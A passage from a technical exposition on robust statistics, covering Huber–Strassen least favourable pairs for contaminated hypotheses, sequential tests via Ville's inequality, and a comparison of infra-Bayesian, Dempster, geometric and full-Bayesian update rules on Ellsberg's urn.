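Each of the other four sets does worse on both counts than some set in the table. If a wrong accusation is t times as bad as a miss, the grocer wants to minimise t·V₀(A) + V₁(Aᶜ). Including large eggs in A adds 0.19t to this sum and subtracts 0.54, so it lowers the sum when t is below 0.54/0.19 ≈ 2.84. Then including medium eggs adds 0.27t and subtracts 0.27, which lowers the sum when t is below 1. Finally, including small eggs adds 0.54t and subtracts 0.19, which lowers the sum when t is below 0.35. Without contamination, these thresholds would be the ordinary likelihood ratios, 6, 1 and 1/6.

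These numbers are themselves the likelihood ratios of two distributions, one from each credal set:

Q₀ = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) and Q₁ = (0.19, 0.27, 0.54).

The least favourable pair consists of Q₀, under which Hill Farm's supplier sends only large eggs, and Q₁, under which Lake Farm's supplier sends only small ones. Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, compares such a pair to the hardliners of two parties, because whoever can convince the hardliners has convinced everyone else.

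Peter Huber found the general form in 1965. The ratio of the least favourable pair is the ordinary ratio p₁/p₀, with values above an upper limit c″ replaced by c″ and values below a lower limit c′ replaced by c′. This prevents a single bad observation from deciding the test. The limits are chosen so that the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. Here the upper limit satisfies 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.6/c″) = 1, which gives 2.84 again.

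More contamination makes the farms harder to tell apart. *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities* (Bednarski, 1981) shows that two such sets overlap exactly when V₀(A) + V₁(Aᶜ) is at least 1 for every event A. When A is "large" and the contamination is ε, the sum is 0.5 + 1.5ε, so the two sets first overlap when ε reaches one third. Both then contain (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the farms can't be reliably told apart, however many eggs are sampled.

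### The theorem

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, extended this result from contamination to all 2-alternating upper probabilities. Their theorem covers any Polish space, which is a space like the real line that has a complete metric and a countable dense subset. It requires V₀ and V₁ to be 2-alternating capacities that also satisfy two continuity conditions, which Buja lists:

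- If events Aₙ grow to A, then V(Aₙ) rises to V(A).
- If closed sets Fₙ shrink to F, then V(Fₙ) falls to V(F), as in Choquet's theorem on random sets.

Let M₀ and M₁ be the sets of all distributions P with P(A) ≤ V₀(A) and P(A) ≤ V₁(A) respectively, for every event A. Then there are distributions Q₀ in M₀ and Q₁ in M₁, with a likelihood ratio π = dQ₁/dQ₀, such that for every t ≥ 0

P(π > t) ≤ Q₀(π > t) for every P in M₀, and P(π > t) ≥ Q₁(π > t) for every P in M₁.

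High values of π are therefore most probable under Q₀ among the distributions in M₀, and least probable under Q₁ among those in M₁.

This makes it easy to find the best test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two single distributions rejects the first when the likelihood ratio is above some threshold, and tosses a weighted coin at the threshold if necessary. If the test of Q₀ against Q₁ has a false-alarm probability of 5% under Q₀, that probability is at most 5% under every distribution in M₀, and the test's power is at least as high under every distribution in M₁ as under Q₁. No other test with the same limit on false alarms can guarantee more power, because it would need more power than the Neyman–Pearson test of Q₀ against Q₁.

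On a finite set of outcomes, the proof follows the grocer's calculation. Because V₀ and V₁ are 2-alternating, t·V₀(A) + V₁(Aᶜ) satisfies the 2-alternating inequality as a function of A, so the union and intersection of two best regions are also best. We can therefore choose a best region for each t so that the regions shrink as t rises. We define π(x) as the value of t at which outcome x drops out.

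The regions are nested, so the argument behind the sorting method gives one distribution in M₀ that attains V₀ on all of them. The same argument gives a distribution in M₁ that attains V₁ on all their complements. If several outcomes drop out at the same t, we also have to divide their probability so that Q₁ is t times Q₀ on each of them. Such a division exists because no region in between does better at that t. On a finite set, this is a case of Jack Edmonds's theorem on the intersection of polymatroids. The egg sizes drop out one at a time, so the sort alone determines Q₀ and Q₁.

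Bednarski's later paper, *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities* (1982), proves that two sets generated by 2-alternating capacities always contain a least informative binary experiment, and derives the theorem from this result. In Lucien Le Cam's terms, a binary experiment is a pair of distributions, one for each hypothesis. One experiment is less informative than another if we can imitate it by randomly garbling the other's results.

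For the farms, the pair Q₀, Q₁ is a garbled version of P₀, P₁. Suppose there is no contamination, but an assistant reports 15% of small eggs as large, 15% of large eggs as small, and 10% of medium eggs as small or large with equal probability. The reports then follow Q₀ if the crate came from Hill Farm and Q₁ if it came from Lake Farm.

### Eggs deleted, added or altered

The contamination set allows extra eggs. Another common model allows someone to alter up to 10% of the eggs in any way. This gives the total-variation ball, the set of distributions within total variation distance 0.1 of P₀. Its upper probability is min(P₀(A) + 0.1, 1) for every non-empty A.

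Both upper probabilities are concave functions of P₀(A), except at the empty set. The corresponding lower probabilities are therefore convex functions of P₀(A), except at the whole set, and this makes them 2-monotone. For any events A and B, P₀(A∪B) and P₀(A∩B) have the same sum as P₀(A) and P₀(B) but are at least as far apart, so a convex function of P₀ has at least as large a sum over A∪B and A∩B as over A and B. Raising the value at the whole set to 1 preserves this inequality, because it adds at least as much to the first sum as to the second.

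The lower probability of a total-variation ball need not be a belief function. For example, the ball of radius 0.1 around the uniform distribution on four outcomes has lower probability 0.15 for a single outcome, 0.4 for a pair and 0.65 for a triple. Möbius inversion gives each single outcome a mass of 0.15, each pair 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, each triple 0.65 − 0.45 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the whole set 0.2. The mass of each triple is −r for every positive radius r up to 0.25. According to Augustin, Strassen first proved the finite version of the theorem for belief functions, which would not have covered this ball, and noticed a year later that 2-monotonicity was enough.

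A third model lets someone delete up to 10% of the eggs and sell the rest. The upper probability of A is then P₀(A)/0.9 or 1, whichever is smaller. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives explicit formulas for least favourable distributions under such subtractive contamination. Bednarski's 1981 paper had already treated upper probabilities of the form min(cP(A), 1) with c > 1 and found that the ratio is clipped there too.

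| What may happen to 10% of the eggs | Q₀ (small, medium, large) | Ratio for a large egg | Lead needed | Average number of eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| deletion | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| addition | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | 2.84 | 3 | 6 |
| alteration | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |

In each row, Q₁ has the probabilities of Q₀ in reverse order, so a small egg cancels a large one. The lead is the number by which large eggs must outnumber small ones for the product of the ratios to reach 20. The last column gives the average number of eggs this takes when the crate comes from Lake Farm and nobody has tampered with it. The grocer who allows for 10% additions needs one and a half times as many eggs as one who trusts both farms.

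The 2026 paper also reports that in all three models the number of observations needed can be very sensitive to the amount of contamination. In the egg example, if the supplier does its worst at Lake Farm, the grocer needs 8.6 eggs on average at 10% contamination. At 30%, just below the one-third at which the sets meet, a large egg has a ratio of only 1.14, the required lead is 24, and the grocer needs 480 eggs on average.

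### An adversary who changes the mixture for every egg

The clipped ratio still gives a valid test when the supplier's mixture changes from egg to egg, even if an adversary chooses the contamination for each egg after seeing all the earlier ones.

For any distribution P in M₀, the expected value of π is the area under the curve t ↦ P(π > t). By the theorem, this curve never lies above the corresponding curve for Q₀. Hence

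P(π) ≤ Q₀(π) ≤ 1,

where the second inequality holds because the sum of Q₀ × (Q₁/Q₀) over the outcomes that Q₀ allows is at most the total probability of Q₁. For the eggs, the expected ratio is 0.80 if the crate comes from Hill Farm without contamination, and it reaches 1 if the supplier sends only large eggs. The unclipped ratio has an expected value of 1 under P₀ but 1.5 under Q₀, so under Q₀ the expected product would grow by half with every egg.

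Let Mₙ be the product of the clipped ratios of the first n eggs. Whatever the adversary does, the expected value of Mₙ₊₁, given everything so far, is at most Mₙ, so the process is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality of 1939, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The grocer can therefore check the product after each egg and blame Lake Farm as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

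With the clipped ratios, the product is 2.84 raised to the number of large eggs minus the number of small ones, so it first exceeds 20 when large eggs lead by three. The adversary's best strategy is to send large eggs every time, and the lead then reaches three with probability (0.19/0.54)³, or 4.4%. With unclipped ratios the grocer would stop at a lead of two, which would happen with probability 2.8% without contamination but 12.4% against this adversary.

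In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas (2024) study this adaptive setting. Huber's sequential test stops when the product leaves an interval, but Huber gave no rule for choosing the interval's ends to meet a given false-alarm probability. Saha and Ramdas use Ville's inequality to control this probability. To cover total-variation balls of radius ε as well as contamination, they divide the ratio from Huber's contamination pair by P₀(π) + (c″ − c′)ε.

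For the eggs the divisor is 0.795 + 2.49 × 0.1 = 1.044, which equals the largest expected ratio in the total-variation ball. If Lake Farm's eggs have also undergone the worst alteration, the logarithm of the resulting product grows by 0.270 per egg on average. The ball's least favourable pair, with ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5, gives 0.275. No valid test can guarantee faster growth than 0.275, because the likelihood ratio already gives the fastest growth for that pair. Saha and Ramdas prove that their test's growth rate approaches the best rate for uncontaminated data as ε falls to 0.

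Under an infra-Bayesian hypothesis about a sequence of observations, the environment has the same freedom as this adversary. Each new observation may follow any distribution in the credal set, and the choice may depend on everything that came before. A learner that drops M₀ when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of dropping it wrongly, even if the environment behaves differently from one round to the next.

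*Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) instead uses a credal set of priors to represent prior knowledge about an unknown quantity. It tests values of that quantity with an e-process, which is a non-negative process that never exceeds some supermartingale of this kind. For example, if someone is 95% sure that the quantity is above 7, their credal set contains all priors that give "above 7" probability at least 0.95. Martin proves a version of Ville's inequality that holds for every prior in the set. The narrower the set, the more the prior knowledge can speed up the test. Using the set of all priors gives the usual guarantee.

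### Repeated draws and the loss of 2-monotonicity

The least favourable pair also works for a fixed number of eggs. In general, if Q₀ and Q₁ are least favourable for one observation, then the distributions of n independent draws from Q₀ and from Q₁ are least favourable for n independent observations (Augustin).

The joint credal set for several eggs need not have a 2-monotone lower probability. Take two independent eggs from Hill Farm, each large with a probability between 0.09 and 0.19. The lower probability that the first egg is not large is 0.81, and the lower probability that both eggs are large or neither is 0.6922. The union of these two events excludes only "the first is large and the second is not" and has lower probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.91 = 0.8271. Their intersection, "neither is large", has lower probability 0.6561. These last two add up to 1.4832, which is less than 0.81 + 0.6922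 = 1.5022, so 2-monotonicity fails. Sorting could therefore give the wrong lower expectation for a payoff on two eggs, but the test still needs only the one-egg ratios.

### Is 2-alternation necessary?

Huber and Strassen remark that their condition is "in a certain sense also necessary". Augustin makes this precise for a finite set of outcomes. If a credal set is the core of its lower probability, and for every distribution Q outside the set there is a least favourable pair for testing the set against Q, then the lower probability is 2-monotone. Lembcke's *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) extends the result to weakly compact sets on Polish spaces. In a parallel result, Bednarski (1982) shows that if least informative experiments exist, then a 2-alternating capacity generates the set.

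The two fair coins with unknown correlation show what goes wrong. Their credal set contains the distributions (a, ½ − a, ½ − a, a) on HH, HT, TH and TT. Suppose we test it against Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A least favourable member of the set would have to attain the upper probability of every event "ratio above t". Except for events about a single coin, each event attains its upper probability only at a = 0 or a = ½. But at each of those values, two outcomes have probability 0 and an infinite ratio, while the upper probability that one of the two occurs is 1.

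So a must lie strictly between 0 and ½, and the ratio must take just two values, one for each face of one coin. If that is the first coin, Q(HH)/Q(HT) must equal Q(TT)/Q(TH), but the first is 4/3 and the second is 1/2. The same argument rules out the second coin, so no least favourable pair exists. There may still be what Augustin calls a locally least favourable pair, which gives the best test at a single false-alarm level but may change with the level.

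The necessity result concerns all alternatives Q at once, so a particular pair of credal sets may have a least favourable pair without 2-monotonicity. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with variance 1, and we test whether its mean lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Augustin notes that the lower probabilities of such families are generally not 2-monotone. But the normal distributions with means 1 and 2 are least favourable, because a larger measurement is always stronger evidence for the larger mean. Augustin also proves that, to test contaminated versions of the two families, it is enough to find the least favourable pair for contaminated versions of these two distributions. Gül (2017), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, nevertheless calls the sets that come from 2-alternating capacities the largest known classes with such tests.

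The theorem also requires each credal set to be the whole core of its lower probability. The hypothesis that the chess players are equally strong is the credal set p₁ = p₂. Its lower probability is 2-monotone, but the core is larger than the credal set. The core contains Q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), under which the first player wins half the games and the second a quarter. If we replaced the hypothesis with the core, we could not rule out Q however many games they played.

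A valid sequential test still exists. The test multiplies a running product by 4/3 when the first player wins, by 2/3 when the second wins and by 1 after a draw. The expected factor is exactly 1 whenever p₁ = p₂, so Ville's inequality applies. Under Q the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.042 per game on average, so the product takes around 70 games to reach 20. Each factor is the outcome's probability under Q divided by its probability under (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), the member of the credal set closest to Q in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

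Saha and Ramdas build on a theorem of this kind by Martin Larsson and colleagues, which gives a growth-optimal factor for any set of distributions and any single alternative. But the chess players still lack a single pair of distributions that gives the best test at every false-alarm level.

### Neighbourhoods based on KL divergence

Contamination sets allow any outcome to appear with probability 0.1, including absurd ones. Gül reports that Dabak and Johnson found this unrealistic for applications where the concern is modelling error, because infinitely large readings almost never occur, and that they proposed using all distributions within some KL divergence of P₀ instead. These KL neighbourhoods do not, in general, have least favourable pairs.

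Within a KL neighbourhood of P₀, the distribution that makes an event A as likely as possible keeps the proportions of P₀ inside A and outside it, because changing them would increase the divergence without making A more likely. In the egg example, the distribution that maximises the probability of "large" therefore keeps small and medium eggs in the proportion 6 to 3, and the one that maximises the probability of "medium or large" keeps medium and large eggs in the proportion 3 to 1. Only P₀ has both proportions, and it maximises neither probability. So no distribution in the neighbourhood attains the upper probability of both events, and the same argument applies to any two nested events.

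A pair whose ratio takes only two values would avoid this problem, but it would require P₀ and P₁ to have the same conditional distributions given some event and given its complement, which they do not. The upper probability of a KL neighbourhood is still a concave function of P₀(A), so it is 2-alternating. As with the chess players, the neighbourhood is smaller than the core of its upper probability. Testing between the cores instead is safe but more cautious.

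*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) describes a partial remedy for single observations, where a best test may exist if the tester is allowed to randomise. This doesn't carry over to products of ratios, so it doesn't help with several observations. With many observations, one can look for the pair whose error probability falls most slowly, by maximising Σ g₁ᵘg₀¹⁻ᵘ over pairs (g₀, g₁) from the two sets and then minimising the result over u between 0 and 1. For the contaminated farms, this gives Q₀ and Q₁ with u = ½ and a sum of 0.91, so the error probability shrinks by a factor of about 0.91 per egg, compared with 0.79 without contamination.

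Gül proves that a least favourable pair, whenever one exists, also solves this problem and minimises a wide class of other divergences. This gives a way to calculate pairs that Huber had to guess, and extends the total-variation result to balls of different radii. If only 5% of Lake Farm's eggs may have been altered but 10% of Hill Farm's, the ratios become 0.3, 1 and 2.75. For KL neighbourhoods, a companion paper, *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026), proves that the many-observation problem has a unique solution.

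### Contamination on the real line

Now let the outcome be a real number, such as an egg's weight, with 10% contamination by arbitrary distributions. Huber and Strassen's condition on closed sets fails. The closed sets [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set as n grows, and the empty set has upper probability 0. But each [n, ∞) has an upper probability of at least 0.1, because all the contamination can lie above n.

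Infradistributions on infinite spaces must satisfy a condition called compact almost-support. For every δ > 0 there must be a compact set K such that, whenever two payoffs agree on K and differ by at most d elsewhere, their values differ by at most δd. The contaminated set has h(f) = 0.9P(f) + 0.1·inf f, which fails this condition on the real line and so is not an infradistribution there. Compact sets on the real line are closed and bounded, so for any compact K there is a continuous payoff that is 0 on K and drops to −1 far away. Its value is at most −0.1, while the constant payoff 0 has value 0. The two payoffs agree on K and differ by at most 1, so no K works when δ is below 0.1.

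For cores of 2-alternating capacities, the two conditions are equivalent. A credal set has compact almost-support exactly when, for every δ > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. Probabilists call such a credal set tight, and by Prokhorov's theorem a closed set of distributions on a Polish space is tight exactly when it is weakly compact. Buja credits Huber and Strassen with the correspondence between their capacities and certain weakly compact convex sets.

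Total-variation balls fail the conditions for the same reason as contamination. Subtractive contamination meets them because its upper probability is at most P(A)/0.9, which tends to 0 on the sets [n, ∞) as n grows. Bednarski's 1981 paper gives the general rule that, for an upper probability f(P(A)) with f concave to meet the conditions on every Polish space, f must be continuous with f(0) = 0. Contamination breaks this rule because its f jumps from 0 to 0.1 at 0.

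The testing theorem still holds despite this failure. For total-variation balls, Bednarski replaces f near 0 by a straight line through the origin, which gives two smaller, weakly compact sets with the same least favourable pair. That method does not cover pure contamination, which Huber and later Helmut Rieder had handled directly. Augustin describes Buja's general solution, which gives the space a different, compact topology with the same events.

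An infradistribution can use a similar device. If we add the points −∞ and +∞ to the real line, the space becomes compact, and h(f) = 0.9P(f) + 0.1·min f satisfies every condition. But a payoff must then have a limit in each direction, which rules out payoffs such as sin x. Alternatively, if the grocer's scale can show only weights from 0 to 200 grams, contaminated readings stay in that range and the problem doesn't arise.

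## Learning that the ball is not yellow: update rules compared

Someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and announces that it is not yellow. Before the announcement, the credal set contained the distributions that give red probability 1/3, black λ and yellow 2/3 − λ, with λ between 0 and 2/3. Bayes' rule updates a single distribution. Several rules for updating credal sets agree with Bayes' rule when the set has one member, but they give very different answers on this urn.

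### One announcement, four answers

The most direct method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Red then has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + λ). This is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if all sixty are black, so red's probability ranges from 1/3 to 1 across the new credal set. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3, and a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.

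The infra-Bayesian update also needs the off-event payoff g, which is what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. The agent who saw heads in the coin example used the same kind of information when it kept counting what it would have earned on tails. In this section, 0 is the worst possible payoff and 1 is the best.

Before the announcement, a payoff f on red and black, together with g on yellow, was worth

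f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), g).

The update rescales these old values so that a payoff of 0 on both remaining colours is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 on both is worth 1.

If g = 0, black never pays less than yellow, so the worst urn has no black balls. The old value is f(R)/3, and rescaling gives f(R), so the agent is certain of red. If g = 1, the worst urn has sixty black balls, and the new value is f(R)/3 + 2f(B)/3. If g = ½, a payoff of 1 on both colours was worth 2/3, so we divide by 2/3 and get

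h(f) = f(R)/2 + min(f(B), ½).

| Update | Value of f | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for every distribution | f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(R), f(B)) | 1/3 | 0 |
| off-event payoff 0 | f(R) | 1 | 0 |
| off-event payoff ½ | f(R)/2 + min(f(B), ½) | ½ | ½ |
| off-event payoff 1 | f(R)/3 + 2f(B)/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The update with g = ½ isn't crisp, because it assigns a sure payoff of ½ the value ¼ + ½ = ¾, whereas a credal set assigns every sure payoff its own value. The update's set of a-measures has two extreme minimal points, and all other minimal points are mixtures of them. One has weight ½ on red, weight 1 on black and b = 0, and comes from the urn with sixty black balls. The other has weight ½ on red, no weight on black and b = ½, and comes from the urn with sixty yellow balls, where the payoff of ½ on yellow contributes the constant term b.

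### The general rule

Let E be the observed event, and write fEg for the payoff that equals f on E and g outside it. Kosoy and Appel define the updated value of f as

(h(fEg) − h(0Eg)) / (h(1Eg) − h(0Eg)).

For a single distribution, g cancels and the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation. For a set of a-measures, the update restricts each measure m to E, adds the expected payoff outside E to b, subtracts h(0Eg) from b, and divides both m and b by the same denominator. The update fails if the denominator is 0, which happens when no payoff on E would have changed the value of the agent's position.

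The denominator plays the same role as the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule. Kosoy and Appel prove that updating a mixture of hypotheses multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its denominator, as Bayes' rule would. For Ellsberg's urn, the denominator is 1/3, the lower probability of "not yellow", when g = 0, and 1, the upper probability, when g = 1. For an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour, it is 2/3 for every g. If a learner starts with equal weight on the two urns, Ellsberg's urn has weight 1/3 after the announcement if g = 0 and 3/5 if g = 1.

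The order of two observations doesn't matter if g stays the same. Updating on E and then F, or on F and then E, compares payoffs that equal f on E∩F and g everywhere else.

The rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) rank f above f′ after learning E exactly when fEg ranked above f′Eg beforehand, for some fixed g. The infra-Bayesian update also subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Kosoy has said that the two rules are equivalent and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

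### Which classes survive

Now let h be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity v, and let V(A) = 1 − v(Aᶜ) be the upper probability. When the off-event payoff is 1, the payoff fE1 reaches a level t on the outcomes of E where f does, and everywhere outside E. Its Choquet integral is therefore the area under v({f ≥ t} ∪ Eᶜ), where {f ≥ t} contains only outcomes in E. After rescaling, the update is the Choquet integral of the capacity

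v₁(A) = (v(A∪Eᶜ) − v(Eᶜ)) / (1 − v(Eᶜ)), for A inside E.

In terms of upper probabilities, this is V(A)/V(E), which is Dempster's rule of conditioning. The same rule combined the two burglary witnesses, and here the second source puts all its mass on E. In the urn, the mass 2/3 on {black, yellow} moves to {black}.

When the off-event payoff is 0, the payoff reaches a level t > 0 only inside E. The update is then the Choquet integral of

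v₀(A) = v(A∩E) / v(E),

which is the geometric rule. It keeps only the masses on sets inside E, so in the urn the mass on {black, yellow} disappears and red gets everything. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, call this naive Bayes' updating. They derive it and Dempster's conditioning from two weakened versions of dynamic consistency, the requirement that plans survive the arrival of information.

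Both updates keep v 2-monotone, because adding Eᶜ to every event, or intersecting every event with E, preserves unions and intersections, and subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number preserves the inequality. The same argument works at every higher order, so a belief function stays a belief function. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the whole update is a Choquet integral, so sorting outcomes by payoff still gives the worst case. This can fail outside that range. If black could pay less than 0, for example, the update with g = 0 would value f at f(R) + 2·min(f(B), 0), which is homogenous but not crisp.

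Conditioning every distribution in the core also has a closed formula when v is 2-monotone:

v*(A) = v(A) / (v(A) + V(E∖A)), for A inside E.

The conditional probability of A is lowest when P(A) is as small as possible and P(E∖A) is as large as possible. The second condition means that P(A∪Eᶜ) is as small as possible. Since A lies inside A∪Eᶜ, the argument behind the sorting method gives a single distribution in the core that meets both conditions.

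Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, reports that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, and separately Jean-Yves Jaffray, proved that v* is a belief function if v is one. There is a short way to see this. Suppose v(E) > 0, and draw sets at random according to their masses until one lies entirely inside E. Collect every outcome of E that belongs to any set drawn along the way. If δ(A) is the total mass of the sets that extend outside E but whose part inside E lies in A, the probability that the whole collection lies in A is

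v(A)·(1 + δ(A) + δ(A)² + …) = v(A)/(1 − δ(A)).

Since δ(A) = v(A∪Eᶜ) − v(A), this equals v*(A). So v* gives the probability that a random set lies inside A, which makes it a belief function. In the urn, the first draw is {red} with probability 1/3, and the collection is then {red}. Otherwise black enters the collection first and red enters at the end. The masses are therefore 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {red, black}, as in the first row of the table.

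For 2-monotone capacities, Pires credits the result to Walley and to Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane. The proof is also short. For A and B inside E, let T(A) = v(A) + V(E∖A) and c = v*(A∩B). Then

T(A)·(v*(A) − c) = (1 − c)·v(A) − c·V(E∖A).

The right side satisfies the 2-monotone inequality as a function of A, because v(A) and −V(E∖A) both do, and it is 0 at A∩B. Hence

T(A)·(v*(A) − c) + T(B)·(v*(B) − c) ≤ T(A∪B)·(v*(A∪B) − c).

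By 2-monotonicity, T never increases as an event grows, so T(A∪B) is no larger than either T(A) or T(B). Dividing by T gives v*(A) + v*(B) ≤ v*(A∪B) + v*(A∩B).

Unlike the two infra-Bayesian updates, conditioning every distribution may leave a credal set smaller than the core of its lower probability, a warning Pires attributes to Jaffray. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls, 30 that are black or yellow and 30 that are green or yellow, and we learn that the ball is not yellow. If the urn has 30s black and 30t green balls, a payoff of 1 on red, ½ on green and 0 on black has expected value (1 + t/2)/(1 + s + t). The lowest value is ½, reached at s = 1 for every t. The new lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and ½ for "red or green", so the Choquet integral is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1/3 = 5/12. No urn gives 5/12, because red has probability 1/3 only if there are 30 black and 30 green balls, while "red or green"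 has probability ½ only if there are no green balls. For this urn, the Choquet integral equalled the lowest expected value before the announcement, but afterwards it is only a lower bound.

Most other infra-Bayesian updates leave the class altogether. The update with g = ½ does so because it misvalues constants. Uncertain observations cause trouble even with g = 1. If an outcome x produces the observation with probability L(x), Kosoy and Appel replace fEg by L·f + (1 − L)·g. Suppose the announcer always recognises red and black but calls a yellow ball "not yellow" a quarter of the time. With g = 1, the new value is

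f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), ¼f(Y) + ¾).

A payoff of 1 on black alone is worth ½, but half that payoff is worth 1/3 instead of ¼. No capacity has a Choquet integral that does this. The adversary now chooses between a black ball and a yellow ball whose announcement is uncertain. The second option is a lottery, like the one that kept the guide's two forecasts from being a capacity.

### Plans made before the draw

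An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan that was best beforehand is still best when the time comes to carry it out. Ellsberg's bets are a good test of this. Suppose the player will hear whether the ball is yellow and can then choose between red and black. In the first game yellow pays nothing, so the choice is between bets I and II. In the second yellow pays 1, so the choice is between bets III and IV. Before the draw, the player prefers I to II and IV to III, so the player plans to choose red in the first game and black in the second.

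After the announcement, both games offer the same choice between red and black. Economists call a rule consequentialist if it depends only on what can still happen. A consequentialist rule must rank red and black the same way in both games, so it violates one of the two plans.

| Rule used in both games | Choice after "not yellow" | Broken plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for every distribution | red | black, when yellow pays 1 |
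| geometric rule | red | black, when yellow pays 1 |
| Dempster's conditioning | black | red, when yellow pays 0 |

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both plans if g is what the game pays on yellow. With that g, it amounts to the geometric rule in the first game and Dempster's conditioning in the second. The update preserves plans in this way for any infradistribution, because the updated value of f is an increasing function of h(fEg), so two payoffs that both equal g outside E keep the order they had before.

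Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, used this dynamic version of Ellsberg's problem to criticise the existing rules, and looked for a consistent rule that still produces a credal set. Their solution applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and which ones depends on the earlier choice and the alternatives to it. In their example, put in Ellsberg's colours, the urn has 120 balls, of which 40 are red and between 30 and 50 are black. Conditioning every distribution gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. The worst case is then 4/9 for a bet on red and 3/7 for a bet on black, so the player again chooses red in both games. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps only the distributions that give red a conditional probability of at least ½ when yellow pays nothing, and at most ½ when yellow pays 1.

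A single updated set that gives red exactly ½ would satisfy the conditions for both games. Adding a third option, a hedge that pays 19/36 on either red or black, rules this out. The original plans are still the best ones, but to keep them the updated set must give red at least 19/36 in the first game and at most 17/36 in the second. The infra-Bayesian updates meet these stricter conditions, since they give red exactly 4/7 in the first game and exactly 4/9 in the second.

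Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as any feasible alternative that pays the same outside E. They show that many stronger requirements can't be met for credal sets in general. The infra-Bayesian rule meets a stronger one, since it preserves the whole ranking of payoffs that agree outside E, but its result may not be a credal set. In Ellsberg's urn with g = ½, payoffs of 1, ½ and ¼ on black alone are worth ½, ½ and ¼ after the update. No credal set gives this ranking, because under a credal set doubling a payoff doubles its value. If payoffs of 1 and ½ were worth the same, both would be worth 0, and a payoff of ¼ would be worth 0 too instead of ranking below them.

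Another way out is to change the original credal set. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2015) explains that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider recover both consistency and consequentialism for "rectangular" sets, in which the probability of the observation and the probabilities given the observation can vary independently. On such sets, conditioning every distribution agrees with the rule that conditions only those most favourable to the observation. To make Ellsberg's urn rectangular, we would have to let yellow have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and, separately, let red have any share from 1/3 to 1 of what remains. Bets I to IV would then be worth 1/9, 0, 1/3 and 0, so the player would prefer III to IV. The player would keep this preference after learning that the ball is not yellow, but most of Ellsberg's subjects chose IV over III.

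### Arguments over the rules

The case for conditioning every distribution is strongest when the question is about the urn itself. If the urn has k black balls, the chance that a ball which is not yellow is red is 30/(30 + k). One announcement doesn't reveal k, so the chance may be anything from 1/3 to 1. Pires argues that a cautious person should not reject a distribution without being sure that it is false. She also derives the rule from the axiom that if a payoff f is worth a sure amount y after learning E, then the payoff fEy, which equals f on E and y outside E, should be worth y before learning E. The conditional lower expectation is therefore the solution of h(fEy) = y. For a bet on red, the equation is 1/3 + (2/3)·min(0, y) = y, so y = 1/3.

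This caution can lead to bad trades. With the two fair coins of unknown correlation, a ticket that pays 1 if the first coin lands heads is worth ½. Once its owner sees the second coin, whichever face it shows, the first coin's probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to 0. The owner would then sell it for 0.1 after either face, and so is certain to end up with 0.1 instead of a ticket worth ½. Statisticians call this widening of the bounds dilation. An agent does not sell if it uses the infra-Bayesian update and counts what the ticket pays if the second coin shows the other face. Before the tosses, keeping the ticket is worth ½ to this agent, and selling it only when the second coin lands heads is worth 0.05.

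Another objection is that conditioning every distribution does not use the observation to judge which distributions are credible. Kovach describes an urn of red, blue and yellow balls whose credal set has three corners.

| Corner | Red | Blue | Yellow | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

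Conditioning every distribution on the announcement "not yellow" does not discount corner 3, even though the announcement had a probability of only 0.4 under that corner. The player is indifferent between red and blue, since each has a worst case of ¼.

The opposite policy is maximum-likelihood updating, which conditions only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. In Kovach's urn only corner 1 remains, and the player is again indifferent, now at ½ each. Discarding corner 2 seems rash, since it gave the announcement a probability of 0.8, only slightly below corner 1's 0.9.

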